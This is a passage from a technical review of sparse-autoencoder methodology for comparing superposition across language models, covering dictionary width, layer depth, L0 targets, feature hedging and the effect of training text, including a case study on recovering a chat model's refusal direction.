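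The model's activations also affect how many latents die. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found more dead latents where the activations had a lower effective rank, meaning that they varied mostly along fewer directions. It found this in the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many deaths to outliers in the activations, and subtracting the mean activation usually prevents these deaths. Subtracting the mean did not work for Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance and about 58% of latents were still dead after training. Starting the latents in high-variance directions can revive them, so even here a low live count may have more to do with optimisation than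 with features.

Wider dictionaries also need more training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. If the same relation held between models, the SAE with 32,768 latents in the table would need nearly three times as many tokens as the one with 6,144. Training both on the same number of tokens could therefore leave the larger model's dictionary further from convergence. Gao and colleagues ran out of compute before their 16-million-latent dictionary converged. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats dictionary width and the diversity of the training activations as joint influences, and reports a separate saturation range for each dictionary size.

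### The geometry of the activations

The OpenAI formula came from a single layer, so it could not show whether the benefit of extra width varies between layers of a model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured this with 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer they fitted the formula without its floor and calculated the width exponent at an L0 of 50. The exponent was high at the first layers, fell to a low in the middle layers, rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through and dropped again at the end. Near the peak it was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that the GPT-4 formula gives at k = 50.

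They then treated each layer's activations as points on a curved surface and estimated the surface's intrinsic dimension and curvature (how quickly it bends away from a flat approximation). Higher values of either should make sparse reconstruction harder, since an SAE reconstructs each activation by adding up a few straight directions.

To test whether this geometry predicts the exponent, they divided each model into four blocks of adjacent layers. They held out one block at a time, along with the layers next to it, and predicted its exponents from the remaining layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together gave an R² of 0.83 for the 2B model and 0.96 for the 9B model. The best prediction from depth alone gave 0.18 for the 9B model and −0.29 for the 2B model, which is worse than guessing the average. A formula using only curvature, fitted on the 2B model, also predicted the 9B model's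 exponents with an R² of 0.92. Fitting it on the 9B model and predicting the 2B model's exponents gave 0.97.

Intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to rise together in these models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 synthetic surfaces to vary the two separately. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell with width, while curvature mostly determined the error that remained in the widest dictionary. Fitting a curve without an error floor can make these two effects look alike. At the three 2B layers with enough dictionary widths to estimate a floor, the exponent was almost constant, between 0.38 and 0.40. Without the floor, the estimates for the same layers ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. A larger model could show a worse exponent for the same reason if its activations have a higher floor and the fitted curve omits it.

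The study's limits affect comparisons between model sizes. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 16,000 and 128,000 for the 9B model. The exponents are therefore estimated over different ranges of width, and when there is a floor, a longer range tends to give a lower exponent. The Gemma Scope team also trained the wider SAEs on too few tokens to converge. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the SAEs with a million latents were trained on about a quarter of the tokens required. Both models belong to one family, so it is unknown whether the relationship holds for Llama or GPT models.

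In Gemma Scope, the choice of dictionary width determines which model has the higher limit on F/m. The 2B model's layers have 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's have 3,584. At the common width of about 16,000 latents, the limit is 7.1 for the 2B model and 4.6 for the 9B model. With the widest dictionary available at every layer of each model, it is about 28 for the 2B model and 37 for the 9B model.

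### Curved features that absorb latents

Extra latents may go to features that the SAE has already found. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied this possibility in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Feature manifolds are features that occupy a curved surface in several dimensions, such as the circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found in their toy networks. An SAE can represent such a circle with a few latents or with dozens that each fire on a short arc. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, using more latents in this way slightly lowered the SAE's training loss.

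Their model treats training as a budgeting problem. The SAE has N latents and assigns nᵢ of them to feature i, so as to minimise the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and L is its loss. They assume that features become rarer with rank i as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. (These α and β are unrelated to the coefficients in the OpenAI formula.) The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

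- **α < β.** Covering a common feature more finely soon stops paying off, so new latents find new features. The number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- **β < α.** Finer covering of common features keeps paying off. The number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the remaining 97 million or so latents on the manifold.

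A live count would include all 100 million. F would rise too, because covering one feature with many latents is a form of feature splitting. If a manifold accounts for 10% of the activation and 1,000 latents divide that share equally, F is twice as high as with a single latent. A model with more curved features could therefore score higher without having more features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, and their own experiments give some reason to doubt it. In the synthetic setting they consider more realistic, points on the manifolds also varied in their distance from the origin, as they would if a feature can be more or less intense. The SAEs then stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They also looked at an SAE family for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. If many latents covered one manifold, their directions should be nearly identical,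 but they found no large group of such latents. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents did have a very close neighbour, and in the one dictionary they examined further, those neighbours were dead.

Their estimate of α does not settle the question. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope latents, whose firing frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. In their model the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model does not allow.

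### Layers at the same relative depth

When two models have different numbers of layers, it isn't obvious which layers to compare. A common solution is to match relative depth, as Gao and colleagues did by using the layer five-sixths of the way through each model in the GPT-4 series. This match is only rough, because the Gemma results show that layers in the same model can differ a great deal in how much they gain from a wider dictionary, and that the geometry of their activations predicts those gains better than their position does.

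The estimates that include a floor come from three layers in each model, at relative depths of about 0.20, 0.48 and 0.76 in the 2B model and 0.22, 0.49 and 0.76 in the 9B model. A rule that matches layers by relative depth would therefore pair them. The exponent hardly changed across the three layers in the 2B model, but in the 9B model it was lowest at the middle layer, which also had the highest intrinsic dimension. Three layers per model are too few to establish a general difference, but they suggest that the gap between the models can depend on the depth at which it is measured.

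Across model families the mismatch can be larger. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that normalised error rose with depth and then fell in the last two layers. In Gemma 2, Zaher and colleagues found that it peaked in the middle layers and rose sharply at the end. The two studies used different SAEs and normalised the error differently, so their absolute values are not comparable. But a researcher who paired the final layers would be comparing a point where error is falling in one model with a point where it is rising in the other.

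Relative depth may still be useful despite these results. Both Gemma models had their late peak at about the same relative depth, and Zaher and colleagues did not test how well one model's depth profile predicts the other's. A safer comparison would measure F/m at many layers in each model and check whether the difference persists when the pairing shifts by a few layers. Matching layers by intrinsic dimension and curvature is another option, but it can remove part of the effect under study. If larger models have higher-dimensional activations because they represent more features, matching layers by intrinsic dimension would hide that difference.

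## The same L0 target in models with different true sparsity

After choosing widths and layers, a researcher has to choose L0, the average number of latents active per token. A TopK SAE uses the same number, k, for every token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so k is the average number per token. JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own activation threshold, reach a target L0 through a penalty in the training loss. Some studies use the same targets for several models. For example, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* used six L0 values from about 50 to 820 on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B.

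Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0, and that an SAE trained at a different one learns the wrong features. If they are right, using the same L0 target for every model can do more harm than reducing reconstruction accuracy, even when the target is reasonably low.

### A toy model with eleven active features

They tested this on synthetic activations with known features. Their toy model has 50 features with perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, so it contains no superposition. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. On average 11 features are active at once, which the paper calls the true L0. The stated probabilities would give an average of about 9.9, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Random correlations make some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less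 often.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature:

| L0 of the SAE | What the latents represented |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, and latents for common features were worst affected |
| 11 | Each latent matched one feature |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were still correct |

A smaller experiment shows that the mixing at low L0 comes from correlations between features. It has five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One of them, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated. The SAE started with the correct dictionary, but during training at an L0 of 1.8, its latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of f₀ and no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the f₀ component was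 negative, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had already described this behaviour in SAEs with fewer latents than features, and named it feature hedging. A latent in these SAEs takes in part of a correlated feature that the SAE has too few latents to represent separately. At low L0, the SAE may have enough latents in total, but it can't use enough of them at once.

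### Lower error with the wrong features

An example adapted from the paper's proof shows why training favors the mixture. Suppose f₁ is active alone on 40% of inputs, f₁ and f₂ are active together on another 40%, and neither is active on the rest. Each has a value of 1 when active, and the SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. With one latent for each feature, the SAE misses one of them whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.4. With one latent along f₁ and the other along the sum f₁ + f₂, its error is zero, so this second dictionary scores better on the training objective even though it has no latent for f₂.

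This change would barely affect the effective feature count F, which is 1.89 for the correct dictionary when both latents are free to fire and 1.97 for the mixed one.

In the 50-feature toy, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the same effect on 100,000 samples. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a correct SAE, which they built by hand from the true feature directions and also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. According to *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same toy, active features have values around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correct SAE leaves out about six of the eleven active features. Because it keeps the largest values, each omitted feature adds about 0.8 to the squared error, for a total of about 4.8, close to the measured 4.88. The trained SAE does better because each of its active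 latents covers parts of several features.

Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. In this toy model, the correct dictionary has higher error than the trained SAE at every L0 below the true one, so researchers using this method would reject it. The trained SAE had lower error even at an L0 of 1, where its latents were almost unrelated to the true features. Matched sparsity frontiers have the same weakness because they also use reconstruction to compare dictionaries.

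Ranking types of SAE by reconstruction can also be misleading. *SynthSAEBench* trained five types on synthetic data with 16,384 features, of which 34 are active on average, at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed the input best but identified the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the input alone, identified the features best despite their poor reconstruction.

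### The theorem and the role of the bias

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of the result for perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent per feature. If a feature is active on some inputs but its latent is left out because k others have larger activations, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the average squared error. Rotating one of the firing latents slightly towards the omitted feature lowers the error. For a small rotation ε, the error on these inputs falls in proportion to ε, while the error on all other inputs rises in proportion to ε². Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

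The proof covers SAEs without biases, which affects how well it fits the experiments. Feature values are positive, so by the proof's argument, any two features that sometimes occur together should mix positively, whatever their correlation. But the five-feature experiment found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. The paper's claim that correlation determines the sign of the mixing does not follow from the proof.

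The decoder bias probably explains the difference. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features, the latent represented the first feature correctly. The decoder bias contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of inputs on which that feature was active. Once the bias accounts for an omitted feature's average, a latent can reduce the error further only by using the correlation between that feature and the one it represents.

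### When L0 is too high

When an SAE's L0 is above the true L0, it has more active latents than it needs, so it can reconstruct the same activation perfectly in several ways. For example, f₁ equals half of f₁ + f₂ plus half of f₁ − f₂. Two mixed latents can therefore reconstruct an input that contains only f₁ as well as one correct latent can, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the correct one.

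The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* shows both kinds of damage in a similar toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the feature correlated with all the others had leaked into every other latent, and latents for common features were worst affected. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, but correlated features were not systematically mixed. At 8, most latents were badly wrong. In a run that gradually lowered L0 from 10 to 2, latents for rare features were worst affected while L0 was too high.

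Damage from too low an L0 is harder to undo than damage from too high an L0. In the 50-feature toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 during training so that it always ended at the correct value of 11. SAEs that started at 20 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. Two SAEs with the same final L0 can therefore mix features to different degrees, depending on how L0 changed during training.

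### One target for two models

Suppose one model has an average of 40 active features per token and another has 80, and a researcher trains SAEs on both with an L0 target of 60. The first SAE has 20 too many active latents, so its latents can mix features arbitrarily, especially rare ones. The second has 20 too few, so its latents mix in parts of correlated features, and the latents for common features are affected most.

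Measuring polysemanticity would reveal mixed latents in both dictionaries, and the gap between the two scores would depend on the L0 target. With a target of 40, the first model's dictionary could be clean and the second's badly mixed. With a target of 80, it could be the other way round. The researcher could therefore reverse the ranking of the two models by changing only the L0 target.

The toy models don't reliably predict which model would look worse at an L0 of 60. In the 50-feature toy model, the low setting did more harm than the high one, but it was also proportionally further from the true L0, at 0.45 times that value compared with 1.6 times. A target of 60 is 0.75 times the true L0 of one model and 1.5 times that of the other. The closest match is the 20-feature toy model with L0 set to 4 and 8, which are 0.8 and 1.6 times its true L0. The high setting did more harm in that case.

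Measures of superposition based on the angles between decoder directions have the same problem. If many latents include part of the same common feature, their directions become more similar. The model with 80 active features would then seem to store its features with more overlap, even if the true feature directions overlapped equally in both models. The difference between 40 and 80 active features could also partly reflect the tokenizers, because L0 counts active latents per token rather than per byte of text.

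### Estimating the true L0

To avoid this, a researcher needs an estimate of each model's true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose one based on the SAE's decoder. Their diagnostic, c_dec, is the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and n is the dictionary width. If two unit-length directions are otherwise perpendicular but both contain a third feature with a weight of 0.3, their cosine similarity is 0.09 instead of 0. Mixing should therefore raise c_dec. The researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest c_dec.

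In the 50-feature toy model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so had to overlap. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same minimum, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Using the same penalty for two models might therefore distort the comparison less than using the same L0, although nobody has shown this for language models.

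The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the authors checked c_dec against sparse probing, which trains a classifier to predict a labelled property of the text, such as its language, from only a few latents. They used more than 100 probing tasks and BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was high at low L0, fell steeply until about 200, then stayed almost flat, with its minimum somewhere in that flat range. Probing performance peaked at around 200, where the curve bends. At layer 12, c_dec was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, and probing performance again peaked near the bend.

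Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up have an L0 below 100. If the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B is about 200, then Zaher and colleagues, who used an L0 of 50, calculated their width exponents from dictionaries with far too few active latents.

The probing results are good evidence that very low L0 values are harmful, but they don't show precisely which value is best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that a large probing suite of this kind was the most reliable of the metrics tested, but was poor at separating variants of the same SAE type. With 16 latents per probe, the setting used at layer 12, a different one of the four variants scored best for each of the three training seeds.

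A lower L0 looks better when the measure is how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested this at one layer, varying k from 10 to 160, and found that the success rate fell as k rose. The paper attributes this to latents being harder to characterize when more of them are active at once. A researcher who scored polysemanticity from such descriptions could therefore see it increase with L0 in a range where c_dec and probing suggest that the features are getting cleaner.

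Hedging in language models also depends less on L0 than toy models suggest. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and measured how far the existing decoder directions shifted along the new ones. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, though some shift remained at 65,536. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had only a minor effect. But this test detects features that the SAE had no latent for, so it may miss mixing caused by too few active latents.

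### Limits of the diagnostic

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low. Its minimum can be too broad to identify a single L0, and c_dec matches probing performance less well at high L0. They tested only a few layers. A version that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

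An average over all pairs can also hide damage to a small share of latents. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If 1% of the latents mixed in the same feature with a weight of 0.5, only about 0.01% of pairs would be affected, and c_dec would rise by roughly 0.00002. Random directions already have a mean absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and about 0.013 in the 9B model's 3,584. Because this baseline differs, only the L0 at which each curve bends or reaches its minimum can be compared between the two models, not the values of c_dec.

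The diagnostic also depends on the assumption that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues found that networks can align features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December". In such a model, the correct dictionary would have a raised c_dec too, and the lowest value might belong to a dictionary that misrepresents the features. Choosing a dictionary for its low overlap is then questionable when comparing superposition, because overlap is part of what the comparison should measure.

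### Whether a model has one true L0

In the 50-feature toy model, the true L0 is an average, and individual inputs have more or fewer active features. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that some tokens in language models carry more information than others, so giving each the same number of latents is inefficient. The theorem implies that using the same number for every input also distorts the dictionary, because its condition holds whenever some input has more than k active features, which happens even if k equals the true average. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes how single latents can drop out of a TopK SAE because others outrank them, although the evidence for their feature is still there. BatchTopK avoids part of this problem by letting the number of active latents vary between tokens.

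The right L0 also depends on the dictionary width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with 25 latents on the 50-feature toy model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. In *SynthSAEBench*, an L0 of 25 suited most SAEs with 4,096 latents, even though 34 of the 16,384 features were active on average. A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so the L0 of about 200 for Gemma-2-2B applies to dictionaries of around 32,768 latents. A wider dictionary would probably need a higher L0.

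A single dictionary may not have one best L0 either. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs. These projections should spread more widely around zero when latents mix features. At an L0 of 750, the projections near zero were more concentrated than at 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but a new cluster of large projections also appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. Per-latent thresholds may be why JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 on the probing tasks.

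Even on synthetic data with a known L0, no setting recovered all the features. The best SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* reached an F1 score (combining precision and recall) of about 0.88 at detecting when features were active, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labeled activations. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their feature but fire more often when it was absent. The best L0 therefore depends partly on which error matters more for the comparison.

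*Methodological disaster zone* raises the more basic objection that an SAE's features are not uniquely determined, even with perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity. If several dictionaries describe a layer equally well, they may use different numbers of active latents, and then the number of active features has no clear meaning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that features are linear directions, which makes the true L0 well defined in their toy models. For language models, their evidence is that c_dec and probing agree at a few layers.

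It is also unclear how much real models differ in this respect. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the only other language model in the study, c_dec had a clear minimum, and the bend and the probing peak were again at an L0 of about 200. A shared target of 200 might have been reasonable for those two models, while one of 50 would have been too low for both. A target of 50 might not have distorted them equally, though, because the amount of mixing also depends on how strongly each model's features are correlated.

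## The text a dictionary is trained on

Besides width and L0, a researcher has to choose the text that supplies the SAE's training activations. Most published SAEs use web text. Features that are rare in that text may never get a latent, even if the model uses them on other text.

### A refusal direction that web text misses

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work linked refusal to a single direction in their activations. To find this direction, a researcher averages the activation vectors at the last token of harmful instructions and subtracts the average for harmless ones. This method doesn't require an SAE, so the direction can serve as an independent check on a dictionary.

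In 2024, a group of researchers used 64 pairs of instructions to find the refusal direction in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They then trained two SAEs on a layer near the middle of the model, each with 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and the same hyperparameters. One SAE learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format as well, so formatting could not explain a difference. They measured L0 and explained variance, which is 1 minus the normalised reconstruction error, on about 40,000 tokens of each kind of text:

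| SAE trained on | Measured on | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| The Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind used more latents but explained about six percentage points less of the variance. For the same model on chat text, the number of active latents was 57 with the SAE trained on chat text and 75 with the other SAE, a difference due only to the dictionary.

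The gap was much larger for the refusal direction. The researchers reconstructed the harmful and harmless activations with each SAE and recalculated the direction from the reconstructions. The chat SAE's version was clearly closer to the original. They also rebuilt the direction from only a few latents, starting with those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

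The top latent in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests. In the Pile SAE, the second-ranked latent fired on newlines and sometimes on the chat format's control tokens, often in text about chemistry. Someone using these latents to measure polysemanticity would score the same layer differently depending on the SAE.

The researchers then trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. For this direction, the training text mattered more than which model supplied the activations. All four SAEs explained between 79% and 81% of the variance on the kind of text they were trained on, with an L0 between 54 and 63, so these overall scores could not have predicted the difference.

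Chat data should favour a refusal feature, and the researchers trained only one SAE per combination of model and text. The experiment therefore shows how large the effect can be for one feature, but a typical feature may depend much less on the text.

### Why frequent features come first

The researchers think the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would do little to reduce the training loss. Their Pile SAE did have a coarser latent related to refusal, which fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

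If features are perpendicular and have a value of 1 when active, leaving out a feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens adds about p to the average squared error. A feature for nested loops might be active on one token in 1,000 in a code corpus and one in 100,000 in web text. A latent for it would then reduce the error 100 times as much in the code corpus, so a dictionary with a limited number of latents could easily include the feature when trained on code and omit it when trained on web text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

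*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, each multiplied by a positive value. The paper calls these M directions atomic features. They must also be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out, which makes it possible to recover the active features from the vector.

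Their recovery principle is about a dictionary with m latents, fewer than the M features, trained on a particular collection of texts. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. The dictionary recovers feature i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that depends on how exact the recovery must be, but not on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the cut-off falls, so larger dictionaries recover more and more of the list, starting with the most common features. The theorem requires the dictionary to use K latents per input and to have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. It also requires any two features to occur apart reasonably often, since no dictionary could separate two features that always occur together.

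The cut-off depends on the training text as well as the width. For example, with C = 1, if the features outside the top m occur 0.01 times per text in total, the theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers every feature found in at least 1% of texts. If the total is 0.04 in a more varied corpus, the cut-off is 4%, and a dictionary of the same width could recover fewer features.

The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If C is 1 or more, it covers no features unless the omitted features together occur at most once per text. If frequency falls with rank i as i^−1.5, the guaranteed number of features grows only as the cube root of the dictionary width m, so making the dictionary eight times as wide guarantees about twice as many features. Their simulations recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

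They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. With 16,384 latents and five different training sets, each pair of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. This is good evidence that SAEs find something more stable than the main directions of variation in a dataset, but some of the training sets shared texts, which probably raised the overlap for those pairs.

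The theory also predicts that feature splitting can reverse. In one model's SAEs, a latent for the prefix "a" covered nearly all its cases when the SAE had 512 latents. With 2,048 latents, it missed most cases of "ab", "ap" and "as", which had their own latents, but with 131,072 it covered nearly all of them again. This reversal disappeared when the narrower SAEs could use as many active latents as the widest ones, so the splitting may have come mainly from an L0 that was too low.

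Peng and colleagues did not test activations from inside a language model, where there is one vector per token. Their results support the claim that common features persist when the text changes, but they don't show how many of a language model's features are common enough to persist.

### How much the feature set changes

The overlap was smaller in a 2025 comparison of SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, and a latent counted as shared if the other dictionary contained one with a similar enough direction. The share depended on the pair of training corpora:

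| Training corpora | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |

TinyStories consists of simple synthetic stories, while the other three are broad corpora made largely of web text. Dictionaries trained on two of these broad corpora still shared less than a third of their latents. Dictionaries that differed only in random seed shared about 55%, and those that differed only in k (16 or 64, on OpenWebText) shared 43%. The training text had a larger effect than the seed or k. The true overlap was probably lower, because several latents in one dictionary could match the same latent in the other.

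The SAEs still reconstructed activations reasonably well on corpora they were not trained on. Two dictionaries can therefore pass the same reconstruction check but divide the activations into different latents, which can give them different values of F.

### Text generated by the model itself

A dictionary can be trained on text that the model itself generates, which avoids an arbitrary choice of corpus. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, gave each model only the token that marks the start of a text and collected what it generated, about 100 million tokens for most models. They reasoned that text outside a model's training distribution can produce latents that reflect the dataset instead of the model.

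To test this, they trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, and measured the share of latents that agreed between the two. They treated higher agreement as a sign that the text suited the model. For two models in the Pythia family, the results were:

| Training text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Generated by the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
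| Alpaca (instructions) | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| FLAN (instructions) | 61.1% | 12.8% |

A model's own text did best in both columns, even against text from a sibling model trained on the same corpus. But its lead over Alpaca is negligible for the smaller model, and each figure compares only two seeds.

Self-generated text gave lower agreement than the Pile for all five models tested (GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models), and lower agreement than FineWeb, another web corpus, for all but GPT-2. Cho and colleagues suggest that web corpora are varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

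Other measures favoured the models' own text. *FaithfulSAE* reports that SAEs trained on self-generated text gave reconstructions with higher classification accuracy than SAEs trained on web text in 12 of 18 combinations of model and task. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer latents that fired frequently on random token sequences. The exceptions were the Pythia models, and the paper attributes this to their being trained only on the Pile. This fits the idea that a dictionary works best when trained on text like the model's pretraining data. But the paper says that Gemma and Llama were trained on plenty of web text, so familiarity should have helped the web-trained SAEs on those models too.

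Generated text can also leave out part of a model's vocabulary. GPT-2's text contained 99.8% of its vocabulary and missed only about 100 tokens, while Gemma's contained 93.4% of a much larger vocabulary and missed about 17,000. Gemma's dictionary could not learn a latent for a feature specific to one of those missing tokens. In a comparison of the two models, the missing latents would look like a difference in what the models represent.

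### More tokens or more varied tokens

The amount of text matters too, but *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* shows that the total number of training tokens can be a misleading measure of it. The study trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with an L0 of 32, and separated the number of different activations from how often each was repeated. With 128 million training tokens in total and 16,000 latents, explained variance was 58% when the SAE was trained on one million activations 128 times each, and 64% when every activation was new.

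Once an SAE had enough different activations to train on, repeating them did almost no harm. With 1.28 billion training tokens, an SAE with 32,000 latents needed only 40 million different activations, each seen 32 times, to come within half a percentage point of the best result. An SAE with 128,000 latents needed 160 million. If two models get dictionaries of different widths, training both on the same limited number of different activations therefore puts the wider dictionary at a disadvantage.

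Repeating activations can't help a dictionary learn a feature that never occurs in them. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs with probability p would be absent from a set of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, this is about 90% with one million activations, 14% with 20 million, and close to zero with 160 million. Real tokens are not independent, since a topic tends to fill a whole document, so rare features are more likely to be missing than the formula implies.

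An SAE's latents can keep changing with more training data after reconstruction has plateaued. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference latent with cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of recovered latents rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%, even though reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier.

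Part of this rise may come from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues say that they used each activation once and trained for the same number of steps at every budget, but with their fixed batch size of 2,048, these claims cannot both be true. If they used each activation once, the smallest run had about 2,400 steps and the reference run had about 244,000. Their results still show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well long before its latents match those of a longer run.

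The choice of training activations can also change the L0 of an SAE with a fixed penalty. In one ReLU configuration for Gemma-2-2B, L0 was about 1,350 with 50 million randomly chosen activations and about 1,200 with activations chosen to be far apart from one another. The second method tends to select unusually large activation vectors, and it often produced latents that were easier to describe. Two teams using the same corpus and penalty could therefore get different results if they sampled activations differently.

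### One text or two

Dictionaries trained on web text will probably fit a web-trained model better than a model trained mostly on code. If the web text is mostly English, they will probably also fit a multilingual model less well.

Suppose each model uses 16 equally active features on an evaluation text that mixes web pages and code. The web model has 12 features for web pages and 4 for code, while the code model has 4 for web pages and 12 for code. An SAE trained on web text has a separate latent for each web feature but only one for all the code features, and that latent carries their combined activation. Merging k equal features with a combined share p is the reverse of splitting, so it divides F by k^p. The measured F is 11.3 for the web model and 2.5 for the code model, but the correct value for both is 16. An SAE trained on code, with the opposite bias, would reverse the order.

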